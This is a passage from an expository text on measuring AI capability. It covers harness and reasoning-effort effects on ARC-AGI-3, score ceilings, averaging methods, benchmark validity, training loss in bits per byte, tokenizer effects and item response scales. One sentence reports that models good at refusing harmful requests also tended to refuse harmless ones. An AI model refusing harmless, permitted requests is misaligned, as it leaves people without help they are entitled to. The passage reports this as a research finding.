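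A benchmark's mix of problems can change while its name stays the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI test results, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, which adds problems from programming competitions over time. Some older models attempted only the first 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones attempted all 1,055. If the later problems are harder, a newer model could be better than an older one and still have a lower percentage.

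### The test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

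ARC Prize's figures, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has more detail on the previous version. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts:

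| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added about 36 points. With the standard harness, changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 points. More effort did not always raise the score, since the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore applies to only one combination of harness and effort in this table.

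OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old messages, the model produced about a sixth as much output, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

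OpenAI sells the model, so it had a reason to look for a more flattering setup. It also did not publish a separate score for each of the two changes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. But these reservations are small compared with the size of the effect, since the score nearly tripled without any change to the model.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it compares all models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its own products use. Both positions are reasonable because the first concerns the model with minimal help, while the second concerns the model together with its provider's memory tools. Voudouris and colleagues compare the problem to a fragile glass in a protective box. The box doesn't make the glass itself less fragile, but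 dropping the box tests the two together. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise counts the model and its surrounding software as a single test-taker when the test involves acting over many steps.

There is some evidence that a change of setup can affect some models' scores more than others', enough to change their ranking. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an older collection of test results. HELM's prompts included a few worked examples and theirs did not. On ten benchmarks the rankings largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four benchmarks where a freely written answer had to match a label exactly, the average was 0.25. The comparison covered just three models, so it is weak evidence.

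A score also depends on the marking rule. ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline, as well as on how many games it completes. According to ARC Prize, people can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A reader who mistook that score for a completion rate would conclude that people fail about half the games.

### Why ten points are not a fixed amount

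Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, and near either end they no longer separate models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so a much weaker model could hardly have scored lower. With the provider adapter, all six effort settings of GPT-6 Astra scored near the top of the scale, within about three points of each other. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

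Between the lowest and highest possible scores, a gain of ten points means that the model solves another tenth of the questions, but how much it had to improve to do so depends on which questions the designer included. Suppose that difficulty had a true scale from 0 to 9, and that a model solved every problem up to its own level. A test has 100 problems, with 20 spread evenly between levels 0 and 4, 60 between levels 4 and 5, and 20 spread evenly between levels 5 and 9. A model that improves from level 2 to level 4 gains 10 points. Improving by one more level adds 60 points, and after that it takes two levels to add another 10. If the model improved steadily, a graph of its scores over time would look like a slow start, a breakthrough and then a plateau, because the problems are spread unevenly across the difficulty scale.

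Which of two score gains looks larger can depend on whether one counts correct answers or errors. A model that goes from 20% to 30% gives 50% more correct answers but makes only 12.5% fewer errors. A model that goes from 80% to 90% gives only 12.5% more correct answers but makes half as many errors. The first gain may matter more to someone who wants to know what a model can newly do, and the second to someone who has to check its work.

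FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 very difficult mathematics problems. If the best score rises from 30% to 50%, the best model can solve 60 more of them. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may be similar and the model may have learned the one technique it lacked for solving them. The score would rise by the same amount either way, so someone has to look at the problems to find out what happened. A score of 50% also doesn't mean that AI is halfway to automating mathematics.

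FrontierMath scores have since neared their ceiling as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, an added set of especially hard problems. A model far better at mathematics could gain only two more points there.

Voudouris and colleagues use a cup of tea to show the problem with reading such a percentage as an amount. Imagine that nobody understands why liquids expand when heated, and we want to know the tea's temperature. We dip in eight indicators, including glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. An indicator responds if the liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so we announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would generally produce a higher number, but the same tea could have come out at 25% or 100% if we had marked the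 tubes in other places.

The tea analogy makes benchmarks look more reliable than they are. An indicator that responds to warm tea should also respond to hot tea, so changing the indicators might make two cups tie but would not reverse their order. Changing the questions did reverse the order of models A and B, because each was better than the other at something.

### Averaging scores from different tests

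Companies and leaderboards often combine several benchmarks into one number. Because the tests have different scales, they may first divide each result by that of some reference system. Fleming and Wallace warned against averaging such ratios in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), which dealt with the speed of computers. They showed that the order of two machines can depend on which machine serves as the reference. The same can happen with AI models:

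| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average relative to D | Average relative to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 20% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Model E | 40% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Model E scores twice as high as D on the first test and half as high on the second. Its average score relative to D is 1.25, so it looks 25% better than D. If we use E as the reference, D looks 25% better than E.

Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of the two ratios. With this mean, changing the reference multiplies every system's result by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. The two models in this example tie. But the geometric mean counts a rise from 1% to 2% as heavily as a rise from 40% to 80%, and a zero on one test makes the average zero. The geometric mean is easier to defend for running times, where a ratio of two means one machine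 takes twice as long, than for scores whose ratios change with the choice of questions.

Another common method sets the worst model on each test to 0 and the best to 1 before averaging. A model's average then depends on which other models are included. If a new model scores outside the previous range on one test, the rescaled differences among the older models on that test shrink, and two of them can swap places in the overall ranking. Item response models can combine tests without these averages, but they need assumptions of their own.

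### Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

A benchmark's name may imply more than its questions can support. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for such problems. According to a summary by Voudouris and colleagues, nearly half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a disputed or missing definition, more than a quarter relied on tasks that were convenient to collect, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons. These faults in design and reporting do not show whether the scores behave as the benchmarks' names imply.

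Desai and colleagues tested this using benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They adapted a two-part check that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a benchmark of something else. Desai and colleagues removed four benchmarks on which scores were near the maximum and four that were sensitive to answer format, then compared the remaining 48.

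Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability ranked models similarly, but mostly they agreed about as well with tests of other abilities. A typical reasoning test, for example, agreed about as well with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only exception. Many safety benchmarks did not agree even with others meant to measure the same property. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced unrelated or even opposed rankings. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

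Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. Averaging the two kinds of test would hide this trade-off, and which model ranked first would depend largely on how much weight each kind received.

In some comparisons, how closely two tests' results agreed depended more on the tests' design than on their topic. Results for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender bias from two different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing an answer format and marking method predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a topic. When they grouped the tests only by whether another language model marked them, a shared topic no longer predicted agreement.

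The study's clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on the reasoning tests than with scores on the other bias tests. When companies release a model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

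The correlations in the capability results cannot establish that reasoning and knowledge are a single ability, because they depend on which models were tested. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate in a group of children aged 4 to 14 for much the same reason. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. They also point out that a safety concept may have several parts, in which case weak agreement between tests need not mean that the tests are bad. But their results do undermine treating a reasoning benchmark score as evidence about reasoning in particular.

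### Ranking, milestones and prediction

People who rely on benchmarks can accept all this and reply that they don't need a unit to rank models, notice when a model can do something new, or predict how it will do on similar work. Nguyen argues that systems have to be tested on a representative sample because nobody can test them on every input they will meet, and that fixed marking rules avoid the ambiguity of human judgement. Voudouris and colleagues deny that benchmark scores measure capability, but still consider them useful for narrow engineering purposes.

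This reply is often right for ranking models. The capability benchmarks mostly agreed with each other, so a model far ahead on one will probably be ahead on others, at least in a group as varied as those 53 models. The order is least reliable for close rivals with different strengths, which are often the models a buyer is choosing between.

We can also recognize a milestone without a unit of capability. With ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores show that models have become much better at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, even though we don't know how much capability a point represents. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

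A benchmark score predicts success on new tasks well when they come from the same pool as the old ones and the setup stays the same, because the score then estimates the success rate the user wants to know. If the mix of tasks is different, the user can reweight the results for each type of task. Suppose that 40% of a company's work resembles the easy questions from the earlier example and 60% resembles the hard ones. Model A should succeed on 48% of this work and model B on 58%, although A led by 76 to 66 on the mostly easy test. The company can work this out only if the developer has published results for each type of question.

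Such a forecast can still fail if the model saw the test questions during training, if the company runs the model in a different harness, or if the types leave out a feature that matters, like the grass behind the cows. To forecast results on tasks unlike any in the test, the company would need to know what makes a task hard for the model, and it cannot learn that from the percentage of correct answers.

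## Why does training loss not supply a unit?

Training loss measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, in bits, a unit that engineers already use. How that relates to capability depends on the text, the tokenizer and what happens to the model after training. Loss does avoid some of the problems with benchmark scores. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, because the correct answer is the next word in the text, so no test writer sets a maximum score. Loss also tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, and researchers can use the curve to predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained.

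### What the bits measure

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the model's loss on it is −log₂ p bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and ten bits for 1/1,024. The average loss over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

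These are the same bits that measure the size of a computer file. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, a 2024 paper, restates a result of Claude Shannon's: the best possible code based on a model's probabilities stores a message in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole message. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well. Code lengths have a true zero at zero bits, and they have a composition rule, since the bits for one passage and the bits for the next add up to the bits for both. Loss therefore has a ratio scale, but it measures the length of a compressed text.

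Even a perfect model has some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. If P stands for the true probabilities behind a text and Q for the model's, then

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a model that assigned the true probabilities. D(P‖Q) is the model's excess over that minimum, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Suppose a text records the tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has a loss of 1 bit per toss. The entropy is 0.81 bits, so the excess is 0.19 bits. On the tosses of a fair coin, the same model also has a loss of 1 bit per toss, but no model could do better. A loss value therefore depends on both the model and the source of the text, and the same value can be optimal for one source but not for another.

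For real text, researchers can only estimate the entropy. They train many models and fit a scaling law such as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the constants. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, which leaves E as an estimate of the floor. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) fitted this formula to 88 models on each of six datasets, using the same tokenizer and training recipe throughout. The estimated floor was 2.15 nats per token for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 0.86 for StarCoder, a collection of code. A loss of 2.3 would therefore be close to the best possible on the web pages but very poor on the code.

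The floor also affects how large an improvement looks. If the floor is 2.15, a fall in loss from 2.40 to 2.30 removes 4% of the loss but 40% of the excess over the floor. If the floor is 2.00, the same fall removes only 25% of the excess. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the floor is fundamentally difficult to estimate, so nobody can yet say with confidence how far a model is from perfect prediction.

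### From bits per token to bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the text. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to encode the same passage of 900 bytes. (A byte is eight bits of storage, enough for one English letter.) One tokenizer cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300. The first model has a loss of 3 bits per token and the second a loss of 2, although they predict the passage equally well. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which is the same for both models:

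bits per byte = total bits ÷ bytes = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

Both models then score 0.67. Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, though many researchers conclude that it does not. Two untrained models show the dependence. The first chooses among 50,000 tokens with equal probability, and the tokens in the test text average 4.5 bytes. Its loss is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, per token, which comes to about 3.5 bits per byte. The second reads single bytes and gives each of the 256 possible values the same probability, so it scores 8 bits per byte. The byte model has the lower loss per token but the higher loss per byte, although neither model has learned anything.

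The head start comes from building the tokenizer from real text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent words end up as single tokens, so a random choice of tokens is far more likely to produce ordinary English than a random choice of bytes. A tokenizer that cut text into two-byte blocks would give no head start. There are 65,536 possible blocks, so choosing among them at random would give a loss of 16 bits per block, which is still 8 bits per byte.

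Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, measured the head start on real text. They built tokenizers with vocabularies from 256 tokens to about a million and calculated the score of a model that treats all tokens as equally likely. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the score was lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and rose to 3.93 with a million. The vocabulary size that gave the lowest score was 504 tokens for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. The merging method also affects the score. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which can merge across word boundaries, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

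We can't tell from untrained models how much of this head start remains after training. In one set of trained models that Schaeffer and Koyejo examined, even the worst scored 0.84 bits per byte on held-out text, far below any untrained model. Training must therefore replace much of what the tokenizer supplied, so subtracting the untrained score would not give a fair comparison. The experiment does show that dividing by bytes fails to remove the tokenizer's influence.

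Comparisons in bits per byte also depend on what researchers hold equal. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that read bytes and models that read subword tokens, which are words or parts of words. The byte models had lower loss when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the subword models had lower loss when both used the same amount of training computation. A byte model takes about four times as many steps to process a text, so it does more computation with the same number of parameters.

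### Lower loss without better answers

People care about bits per byte mainly because they expect a lower value to mean a better model. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this first on untrained models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When they varied the vocabulary, the loss on the correct answer's letter ranged from 4.34 to 10 bits per byte. Accuracy stayed at 22.95% because the model always picked the first option.

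They then studied trained models. Another researcher, Clara Meister, had trained a 24-layer network 85 times on the same documents in the same order, each time with a different tokenizer. For each of four benchmarks, Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated each model's bits per byte on the questions and reference answers, and compared it with the model's score. If lower loss meant better performance, the correlations between the two would be close to −1.

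| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation between bits per byte and score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.30 |

Even on GSM8K, differences in loss account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise is part of the reason, since training the same model twice can change its score almost as much as changing the tokenizer. But even with this noise, the correlation could have been as strong as 0.51 on MBPP and 0.90 on BLiMP, and every observed correlation was less than half the maximum possible given the noise.

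Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenizers, replied that researchers should calculate bits per byte on a held-out sample of the training text, where he considers it a good early signal of performance. Meister's models partly support this. Their loss on held-out training text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, which is strong enough to be useful, but only −0.16 with MBPP scores. When Schaeffer and Koyejo used multilingual text instead, the correlation with MBPP scores became +0.36, so the models that compressed the text worse tended to write better programs. Someone could use held-out loss to guess which of these models is best at school mathematics, but a measure of capability should not reverse direction when the text changes.

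Why would a model get better at predicting correct answers without getting more of them right? Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three terms. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers Paris and Lyon. A model has a 1/8 chance of replying with one of the two options at all. If it does, it has a 1/2 chance of choosing Paris. If it chooses Paris, it has a 1/4 chance of writing the answer in exactly the form that the tester scores. The probability of the scored answer is 1/64, so it costs 6 bits:

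- 3 bits for the format, because most of the model's probability goes to replies that are not among the options;
- 1 bit for the decision between the options;
- 2 bits for the rendering, the exact wording.

If a new tokenizer raised the first chance from 1/8 to 1/2, the loss on the answer would fall by two bits, but the model would be no better at telling Paris from Lyon. In a multiple-choice test, the tester compares only the offered options, so accuracy depends only on which one the model favors.

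Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated these terms for 49 trained models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They used two sets of models and two ways of scoring each benchmark, which made sixteen comparisons. In all sixteen, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term. Half of these comparisons are weak evidence, because the models had to answer with an option's letter and did no better than chance. In the other half, which used the full text of the answers, the decision term typically accounted for between 0.03 and 0.46 of each bit of difference in loss between two models.

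### The tokenizer trilemma

One alternative to bits per byte is the unigram-normalized loss, which measures how much better a model predicts text, per token, than a reference based only on how often each token occurs. Its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte, across 56 training runs. But the runs used models of very different sizes, and larger models do better by both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary size also differed between the two measures. Bits per character was always lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest between 10,000 and 48,000.

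Schaeffer and Koyejo went on to prove that no formula can meet three natural demands at once:

1. Only the truth scores best. With a given tokenizer, a model whose probabilities match the true source of the text gets a better expected score than any other.
2. Same predictions, same score. If two models with different tokenizers give every text the same probability, their scores are equal.
3. Untrained models tie. Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

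To prove this, let A and B be untrained models whose tokenizers give them different predictions, like the 50,000-token model and the byte model above. Suppose the text is drawn from A's probabilities, and build a third model, C, that uses A's tokenizer but copies B's predictions exactly. The first demand requires A to score better than C, because A's probabilities are the true ones and C's are not. The second requires C to score the same as B. A therefore scores better than B, which violates the third demand. The argument assumes that C can represent any set of probabilities, which a real network of limited size may not be able to do.

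Bits per byte meets the first two demands but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would meet the third but violate the second, because two models that make identical predictions could then get different scores. For a measure of prediction, the third demand seems the right one to give up. The untrained token model does encode English in fewer bits than the untrained byte model, and the second demand is a form of substrate-independence, which any measure of capability would also need. This argument supports bits per byte only as a measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict text.

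### Different texts space models differently

A measure of capability should also give the same result when we replace one fair sample of text with another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that losses on different texts are closely related. If L₀ and L₁ are the losses on two texts, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors, then

L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of texts. This is a shifted power law: the excess on one text is proportional to a power of the excess on the other. The fitted curves also gave good predictions for models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fit.

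The exponent κ determines whether comparing the sizes of two improvements gives the same result on both texts. It would if κ were exactly 1, because the two losses would then be related like Celsius and Fahrenheit. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on different datasets, κ was close to 1, ranging from 0.88 to 1.13, even though some of the datasets contained only code and others contained none.

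The agreement is weaker when they trained a model on one text and tested it on benchmark answers. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, κ was 1.08 for HellaSwag, which asks how a passage should end, and 0.36 for ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Their fitted curves imply the following losses, in nats per token:

| FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag answers | ARC-Easy answers |
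|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns. But the first improvement is twice as large as the second on FineWeb-Edu, 2.1 times as large on HellaSwag and only 1.3 times as large on ARC-Easy. Readings from the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers differed in the same way, and we can't tell from the losses which text has the right spacing.

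Models trained on different data may not even follow the same curve relating one loss to another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training) to see whether changing one aspect of training at a time shifted this relationship. Changing the training data shifted it substantially. The architecture and tokenizer usually had little effect, and the model's size and the training algorithm's settings had almost none.

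For example, they trained two 421-million-parameter models with the Mamba architecture on different collections of web text. The average loss on general text was 3.61 for the model trained on C4 and 3.63 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but their average losses on benchmark answers were 4.75 and 3.88, respectively. Replacing Mamba with the very different Llama architecture changed the C4 model's losses only slightly, to 3.58 on general text and 4.78 on benchmark answers. These results support using loss to compare architectures when the models learn from the same data. They count against using it to compare different companies' models, which are trained on different and mostly secret data.

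The small effect of tokenizers is compatible with Schaeffer and Koyejo's findings because the two studies compared different quantities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared one loss with another, both in bits per byte. If a tokenizer reduces the number of bits needed to encode text in general, both losses fall and the model can stay near the same curve. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared loss with the number of correct answers, which need not change when the loss falls.

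The range of models also differed. The 6,000 checkpoints included models at early and late stages of training, so their losses differed widely and a small shift due to the tokenizer would hardly show. Meister's 85 models had the same layers and training documents, so they were much closer in quality and a small shift could easily change their order. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested only a few tokenizers, some of them nearly identical. The findings are compatible because bits per byte can reveal a large difference between models but is a poor way to choose between tokenizers.

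### When loss predicts task results

Despite these problems, loss can track benchmark scores very well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the old idea that compression and intelligence are closely connected. They ran 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured each model's loss as the number of bits per character it needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. Average loss and average score had a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about three percentage points, even though the models had different tokenizers and architectures.

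Huang and colleagues were careful about the conditions:

- They chose texts to match the benchmarks. Predicting mathematics scores from web pages, or knowledge scores from code, gave much weaker correlations.
- They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, because a model that can see more of it predicts better.
- They used only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or solve problems.
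- They restricted the study to well-trained models, since weak models score near chance on many benchmarks whatever their loss.
- They left three models out of the mathematics analysis because these had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training.

This is good evidence that loss separates strong base models from weak ones. But the general-purpose models ranged from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and larger models usually do better on both measures. Differences in size produced the 0.989 correlation between the two loss formulas, which disappeared among models of equal size, and they may account for much of this correlation too. The straight line doesn't give capability a unit either, because it relates loss to an average of benchmark scores, whose intervals depend on which questions the test designers chose.

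Results for individual tasks are less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how performance on each changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to allow a reliable forecast. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern or showed no trend.

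Measuring loss on different text could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, to compare models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models did better when the models compared had the same loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when they had the same loss on computer code.

The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models and may not apply to others. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed irregularly in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different answer choices and model designs. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make more tasks predictable. For now, a forecaster has to check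 the relationship between loss and performance for each task and each way of testing it.

Loss can fall smoothly while performance on a task temporarily declines. In *Copying Before Suppression*, a 2026 study of a small model called Pythia 160M, average loss on general text fell from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training. Over the same period, accuracy on a two-choice test dropped below chance and then recovered.

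The average can also hide important changes. Suppose a model learns to give the one difficult token in a 1,000-token proof a probability of 50% instead of 1%. Its loss on that token falls by 5.6 bits, but its average loss over the proof falls by less than 0.006 bits per token. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

### What happens after pretraining

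Most of the evidence so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then put the model through post-training, where the aim is no longer to predict ordinary text. They may fine-tune it on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts at a task more likely. Huang and colleagues excluded post-trained models because such models have learned to predict replies to requests, so their loss on arbitrary text is no longer a fair summary of what they can do.

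Post-training can change benchmark scores a great deal. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that it raised the SmolLM3 model's mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8% and its instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the post-training data included the training questions of both benchmarks. The pretraining loss was fixed before post-training began, so it cannot reflect the gain, whether the cause was familiarity or better reasoning.

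Pretraining loss is an unreliable guide to a model's final capability because models do not gain equally from post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, another 2026 paper, compares copies of a one-billion-parameter model trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small during training. The copy with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than copies with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) lists five other studies in which a better predictor of text did not reliably become a better model after further training.

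One likely reason is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that attempt and make it more common, but there is nothing to reward if the model never solves it. Earlier research cited in *The Coverage Principle* found that a model's success when it keeps the best of many attempts is a strong indicator of how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Average loss across a whole text reveals little about whether the model might write a rare correct solution.

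Loss is much more useful when developers keep the rest of the process the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games, then on examples of chess reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how well the models played at the end. Models that had seen more pretraining text also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A developer with a settled training process can therefore use loss to plan the next model, although the relationship might not hold for another developer's process.

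Tools and extra working time weaken the link further. Testers calculate loss on a fixed text, where the model always sees the correct preceding words. When a model does a task, it writes its own text and has to recover from its own mistakes. It may also search for information, run programs or reason for a long time before it answers. A calculator can let a model that multiplies large numbers badly get every product right, but it does not change the model's loss on a page of arithmetic. The memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games did not change its loss on a fixed text either.

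## Can many benchmarks be combined into one capability scale?

Examiners have long used item response theory to compare pupils who sat exams of different difficulty. Applied to AI, the method could produce a scale that extends beyond the top score on any single benchmark. A prominent attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks.

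### From chess ratings to test results

The formula behind the index is closely related to the one behind chess ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength s, which is a positive number, and the chance that player A beats player B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in three games out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent, so "twice as strong" has a definite meaning, but as a claim about the odds of winning.

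Elo ratings, used in chess, are logarithms of these strengths. A rating equals 400 log₁₀ s plus a constant. A lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, counting a draw as half a win, whether the two ratings are 300 and 200 or 3,000 and 2,900. The constant is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

The odds of winning can also make a small difference in ability look large. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will almost always hire Alice, so a rating based on job offers would put her far ahead. If the employer can detect only differences of 50% or more, the choice will be almost random and the same rating would put the two nearly level. How sharply a contest or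 test separates its participants is called its discrimination.

The Rasch model treats a test as a series of contests between a solver and the questions. If the solver has ability θ and the question has difficulty b, then

P(right answer) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where e is the constant 2.718. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with e^θ as the solver's strength and e^b as the question's. Here are two invented models that fit it exactly, with the odds of a right answer in brackets:

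| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 80% (4 to 1) | 50% (1 to 1) | 20% (1 to 4) |
| Model G | 89% (8 to 1) | 67% (2 to 1) | 33% (1 to 2) |

Model G leads Model F by 9 points on the easy question and by 17 on the medium one, but its odds of answering correctly are twice F's on all three questions. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so G's ability is 0.69 units higher. A tester could drop any two of the questions and still get the same difference in ability.

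### How overlapping tests link models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
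- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The higher it is, the faster scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is the link function here, the assumed curve that connects capability to scores.

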